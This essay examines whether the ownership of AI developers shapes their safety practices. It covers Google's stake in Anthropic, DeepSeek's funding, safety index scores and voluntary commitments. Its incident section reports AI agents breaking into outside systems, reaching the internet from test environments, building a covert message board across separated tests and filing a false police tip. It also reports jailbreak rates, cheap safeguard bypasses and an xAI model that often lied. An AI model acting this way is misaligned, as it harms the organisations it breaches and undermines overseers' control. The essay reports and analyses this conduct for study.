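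Google's stake in Anthropic could matter more if a scandal at one company hurt both. If an accident with Gemini led governments to restrict all frontier models and Anthropic's shares fell by a tenth, Google would lose nearly $15 billion on its holding. If skipping the tests raised the chance of this by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $147 million, more than the $100 million saved. But the accident might instead drive Gemini's customers to Anthropic, which would raise Anthropic's share price and offset part of Google's loss.

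Google also earns money as Anthropic's supplier. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $17 billion a year, however much computing power it uses. A fixed payment gives Google a reason to want Anthropic to survive, but no reason to let Anthropic outcompete it. Google also keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud service, and this income grows with Anthropic's sales.

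These ties could also help Google compete. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own need for computing power first, and may learn things about Anthropic that help their competing products. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Google does not appear to be competing less hard because of its stake. It reorganised its AI leadership in August 2026 while trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

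### How DeepSeek came to take outside money

Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it through the fund, which had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips. Liang controlled both companies, so High-Flyer was not strictly a parent, and he did not have to persuade any investor to pay for research. He said at the time that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem than money.

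DeepSeek first raised outside money in June 2026. Liang supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). A far larger round followed in October. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (Eastmoney, 2026) gives the amount that came from state investors, citing The Information. *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global, 2026) gives the valuation after the second round.

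| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

The state investors in the second round included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom. All the investors in that round own a combined 17.3% of DeepSeek. If they all paid the same price per share, state investors own roughly 5% of the company, counting both rounds.

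In the first round, almost every outside investor had to put its money into an entity Liang holds, give up its votes and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner. The exception was China's national AI fund, but its 1 billion yuan bought only about 0.25% of the company. Liang therefore kept control. According to one of Jiang's sources, he told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

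That message should discourage investors who want quick profits, but nothing in it favours caution. The Chinese government can influence DeepSeek far more through laws, chip supplies and permits than through a 5% stake. State ownership has not made operators in other industries more careful, so there is little reason to expect these shares to have that effect on DeepSeek.

### Tests of DeepSeek's models

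The best-known safety tests of DeepSeek's models date from 2025, when the company had no outside investors. That January, it released R1, a reasoning model, along with its weights. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania then used an automated method to disguise 50 harmful requests. R1 complied with all of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 96%, and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version of R1 with a common technique for bypassing safeguards. The model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center has an interest in making American models look good, but its result agrees with the earlier one.

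DeepSeek published its own safety tests that month, with a paper on R1 in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's from OpenAI, and rated the model as much safer with the filters used in DeepSeek's own service. It also acknowledged that people who download the weights can run the model without those filters. The disclosure was frank, but it came eight months after the release, when DeepSeek could no longer withdraw the model.

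These tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. For a model that anyone can alter, it matters more whether its developer checked for dangerous abilities before releasing the weights. Investors did not cause R1's weak safeguards, which might be a shortcut or might reflect a judgment by Liang that the model was not capable enough to do serious harm. That judgment would be a low estimate of *d*, the added chance of harm in the shortcut condition.

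### Chinese developers with other owners

Zhipu and MiniMax, two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Funds backed by several local governments had already invested in Zhipu. In June, Zhipu's market value was $95 billion and MiniMax's was $17.7 billion, according to Jiang. Another competitor, Moonshot, was still private and worth about $30 billion. Alibaba funds its Qwen models with money from its other businesses, much as Google does for Gemini.

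All of these companies have released model weights, so DeepSeek's unusual funding cannot explain why it does the same. A more likely reason is that open models win users abroad for companies that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. Zhipu, unlike DeepSeek, signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, but it missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing the safety framework it had promised. Zhipu was still private at the time, so the missed deadline is not evidence about the effect of a stock market listing.

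### Caution without outside investors

Neither Google DeepMind nor DeepSeek shows that freedom from outside investors makes a developer more careful. Google held back its chatbot until it had a serious competitor, then hurried to release it. DeepSeek released models with weak safeguards while it answered only to its founder. Alphabet has public shareholders, but they can't outvote Page and Brin, and Google DeepMind never needed the shareholders' approval for a funding round.

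A developer with no outside investors avoids one source of pressure but also lacks a possible source of supervision. At newly listed coal companies, violations hardly rose where committed investors held shares. Nobody outside DeepSeek had a comparable reason to question Liang about R1, and no outsider could make Google publish the Gemini report on time. But investors who give up their votes, as most of those in DeepSeek's first round did, are unlikely to supervise much either.

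Two developers are too few to rule out a safety benefit from parent-company funding. DeepMind might have released a chatbot earlier if it had needed revenue to survive, and Google has funded years of safety research that brought in no sales. DeepSeek will provide a better test, because its funding has changed while its founder has stayed in charge. If it starts testing models less before release now that it has investors to repay, and its competitors have not made the same change, that would be evidence that the investors' money affects how safely it behaves.

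## Safety records of AI developers set beside their owners

Developers' safety decisions are hard to compare because each developer faced different circumstances. Four research teams have reduced this problem by asking the same questions about several developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the text of developers' safety policies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks how far companies kept promises they made from 2023 onward. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analyses published research.

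The table lists their results beside each developer's owner. Index scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the last column shows whether other researchers cited a company's safety papers more than those of any of six leading US universities.

| Developer | Owner, and who controls the board | Safety Index, 2026 | Text of safety policy, 2025 | White House promises, 2024 | More cited than universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
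| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026; a trust elects four of seven directors and the founders normally choose the rest | 2.66 | 34% | 80% | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private; a foundation appoints all directors | 2.28 | 33% | 83% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders hold just over half the votes | 2.01 | 20% | 77% | Yes |
| Meta | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg controls the board | 1.32 | 21% | 67% | Not reported |
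| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed; investors include funds backed by local governments | 0.88 | No policy | Did not sign | Not studied |
| Alibaba Cloud | Its parent company, Alibaba | 0.87 | No policy | Did not sign | Not studied |
| xAI | SpaceX; Elon Musk controls the board | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign | Not studied |
| DeepSeek | Private; Liang Wenfeng controls it | 0.47 | No policy | Did not sign | Not studied |
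| Mistral | Private French company | 0.33 | No policy | Did not sign | Not studied |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with structures meant to protect a mission, rank in the top two in all three columns of scores. The scores predate Anthropic's stock market listing, so they cannot show its effect.

### How the scores are made

For the index, seven experts graded developers from A to F in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as results on safety tests, outside testing before release and protection for whistle-blowers. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, or easily tell whether a developer does little on safety or only discloses little.

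The index is partly circular as evidence about ownership. One indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit, so Anthropic and OpenAI can earn credit for the structure whose effect is in question. But this does not explain their lead. Without the entire governance and accountability area, which includes that indicator, Anthropic would score about 2.6, OpenAI 2.3, Google DeepMind just over 2.0 and Meta 1.3, which leaves the order unchanged. Other indicators reflect the institute's own views and methods. For example, developers get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

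The policy scores measure how much a developer promises in writing, whether or not it keeps those promises. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its policy is more explicit. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42, which is not in the table, came third with 24%, but SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's policy. The scores predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

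Wang and colleagues turned eight promises AI companies made to the White House into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI passed 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. These gaps are too small to mean much, since the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. Microsoft is an ordinary listed company with no controlling founder, yet it passed only two fewer than Anthropic.

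One of the 30 questions, whether a company gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority, bears directly on safety shortcuts. Google passed, while OpenAI and Anthropic failed. A pass could be generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that contradicted it. For example, Meta passed on protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

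Published research is the weakest of these measures. Strauss and colleagues found 383 company papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. A high citation count shows that a paper was influential, but not that its publisher was careful with its own models. OpenAI published widely cited safety research in the same years that its managers refused to give its safety team the computing power they had promised it. Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4% of company papers dealt with risks that appear once people use a model, such as persuasion, misinformation and bad medical advice. This measure also misses any work that a company keeps secret.

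Tests of the models themselves also provide some evidence. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on xAI's and Google's were each broken for less than $300. This test measures safety more directly than any score for paperwork, but it covers only deliberate misuse and not, for instance, whether a model would escape its developer's control.

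### What nine developers can prove

If ownership had no effect and the index ranked the nine developers at random, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the first two places 1 time in 36, or just under 3% of the time, because nine developers make 36 possible pairs. Many researchers would call a result that rare statistically significant.

The calculation treats OpenAI and Anthropic as independent, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought its methods, contacts and worries about AI with them. The habit of testing models for dangerous abilities could have spread from one to the other whatever their legal form. If the two count as one developer among eight, that developer would come first by chance 1 time in 8. For that chance to fall to 1 in 20, there would have to be at least 20 independent developers, and there are not that many at the frontier. Later editions of the index will add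 little evidence, because they will mostly grade the same companies again.

Rare patterns are also easy to find after the fact. The five developers that answered the institute's survey are the five with the highest scores. This would happen by chance only 1 time in 126, so answering the survey predicts the ranking better than ownership does. Answering doesn't itself make a developer's models safe. More likely, developers that take safety seriously are more willing to answer, and their answers give the experts more to reward. A mission-protecting structure could similarly be a sign that the founders were already worried about safety.

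The ranking also correlates with country and business model. The first four developers are all American, and three of the other five are Chinese. The four non-American developers all release model weights, which makes safeguards easier to remove. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a new comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

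Comparing developers with similar owners avoids some of these problems. Founders control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX through special voting rights, yet Google DeepMind scored 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge throughout. Developers controlled by founders can therefore get very different results, which may depend on the founder, the managers or the pressures of the moment.

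### Incidents that developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published more about their own failures than a simple ranking can reflect. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A week earlier, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

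The length of a developer's published incident list depends on how many incidents happened, how many the developer noticed and how many it chose to publish. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents, notices 15 and publishes all 15. Another has 100, notices 10 and publishes two. The first developer had a fifth as many incidents, but its list is more than seven times as long.

A developer's known safety record depends heavily on whether it searches for incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and publishing, but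 it had missed these incidents when they happened.

Delays and repeated failures are more informative than the number of incidents. OpenAI's agents used a message board to communicate between tests that were meant to stay separate. OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service behind it, but the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic took two months to detect and report that Claude had sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. It has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a better sign of care than the disclosure alone because it limits Anthropic's own testing.

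These lists cannot show whether a trust or a foundation makes incidents rarer unless developers with other owners search their own records as thoroughly and publish what they find.

### The argument that competition overrides ownership

Some people think the race to build better AI makes these differences in ownership unimportant. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a version of this argument that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in July 2024. They argue that frontier models cost so much that only profit-seeking investors and suppliers will fund them, and that these funders will not tolerate precautions that reduce their returns. On this view, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must act as if it cared only about profit, and will drop any policy or structure that gets in the way.

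The claim about money is largely right. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, which is more than any charity could pay. DeepSeek had no outside investors when the institute chose companies for its index in April 2026, and none of its models was among the ten most capable. A shortage of chips may have held it back more than a shortage of money, though. Google and Meta can pay for AI from the profits of their other businesses, so the claim applies mainly to developers without such income.

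There is less evidence that funders punish caution. SoftBank made $20 billion conditional on OpenAI's legal form, but no investor is known to have made funding conditional on skipping a safety test. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 while keeping its best model from the general public and refusing the Pentagon's terms. So many investors wanted shares that none could credibly threaten to cut off the company's funding. Investors might react differently to a two-year delay, which no leading developer has tried. Their power probably varies with the company, the decision and the timescale, as *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* suggests.

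The record best supports the claim that developers drop promises that become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this happened before governments had put a lasting alternative in place. Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation, Alphabet's wealth and Zuckerberg's votes at Meta did not prevent the companies from backing away from their promises.

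Gallagher, whose organisation tracks changes to developers' safety policies, describes similar behaviour under several kinds of owner:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its first model with a "high" rating for hacking ability. It did not clearly apply all the safeguards that its policy required at that level, and argued that the wording was ambiguous.
- **Google** released an upgrade to Gemini the same month that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for an earlier model. It relied on its published safety evaluations of the earlier model, and said that it had done further tests without publishing them at the time.
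- **xAI** released a model that lied 71.9% of the time a week after publishing its 50% limit on lying, on the ground that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

However, developers usually blame such retreats on their competitors, not their investors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first scaling policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Acknowledging such abilities would have forced Anthropic to slow down while others kept building. In September 2026 the heads of the largest developers said publicly that none of them could slow down alone. An owner with no interest in profit would feel the same pressure if they believed a careful developer needs to stay at the frontier to have any influence. This makes investors a less important cause, but it strengthens the conclusion that changing the owner would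 achieve little.

Developers under the same financial pressure still behave differently. Anthropic refused military terms that Google accepted. xAI offered a "Spicy" mode when other leading developers did not, and FAR.AI found large differences in how well developers' safeguards worked. Every developer must earn enough to keep up with its competitors, but whoever controls it can choose how to spend anything beyond that. If a developer earns $50 billion a year and needs $45 billion to keep up, the other $5 billion can go to precautions or to moving faster. This surplus will shrink if the cost of keeping up grows faster than revenue.

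The reply shows that competition leaves developers some choice, but not that ownership explains what they choose. Two companies that care only about profit could still behave differently if one sells to banks, which demand reliable models, and the other attracts users with an irreverent chatbot. Their leaders' beliefs about the danger could matter too. These explanations are hard to separate without a developer that changed owners but kept the same customers and leaders.

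### Rules that bind every owner

If developers take shortcuts mainly because of competitors, a rule that binds all of them should help no matter who owns each developer. In the earlier example, a rival's launch meant that skipping the tests would save $400 million instead of $100 million, which led a decision-maker who kept 30% of the saving to skip the tests. If a law makes the rival run equally long tests, the saving returns to $100 million. The decision-maker's share falls to $30 million, less than the $50 million that the added risk would cost them, so they now prefer to run the tests.

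The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) reports that American developers signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The commitments are called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

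The deadline for hiring auditors should have the most effect on developers that have done little voluntarily. The institute's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no way to audit compliance with the safety policies at Google DeepMind or Meta. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire auditors.

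The promises of 2023 give reason to be wary of voluntary commitments. The 16 companies that made them passed, on average, only 53% of Wang and colleagues' questions, and the White House had set up no way to check on them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do, fit its type of business and require evidence that the public can verify. The new deadline is more specific than most of the 2023 promises. Whether the public can verify the results will depend on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

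Laws can penalize developers for breaking their safety policies, but current laws let the companies decide much of what those policies say. California's law fines a developer at most $1 million, about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation, each time it breaks its own policy. Just before that law took effect, Anthropic published a second, much thinner policy to comply with it, and OpenAI later did something similar. So the two developers with structures designed to protect their missions both kept their more demanding promises out of the legally binding document. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the thinner policy is so easy to follow.

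Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the developers to write the standards. In financial accounting, an independent board of experts writes the rules that auditors apply, and a government agency oversees the board. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended California's lighter approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best methods. An expert board would partly answer that objection because it could revise its standards faster than a legislature, but it would still need specialists who do not depend on the developers for their income.

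Ownership would still matter even under good common rules. Safety violations rose at coal mines after publicly listed companies acquired them, despite regular inspections. At nuclear reactors, which regulators supervise more closely, a stronger profit motive did no measurable harm. Ownership seems to matter less where enforcement is strict. The voluntary accord is weaker than either system and covers only American companies, so DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral can keep releasing models without an auditor.
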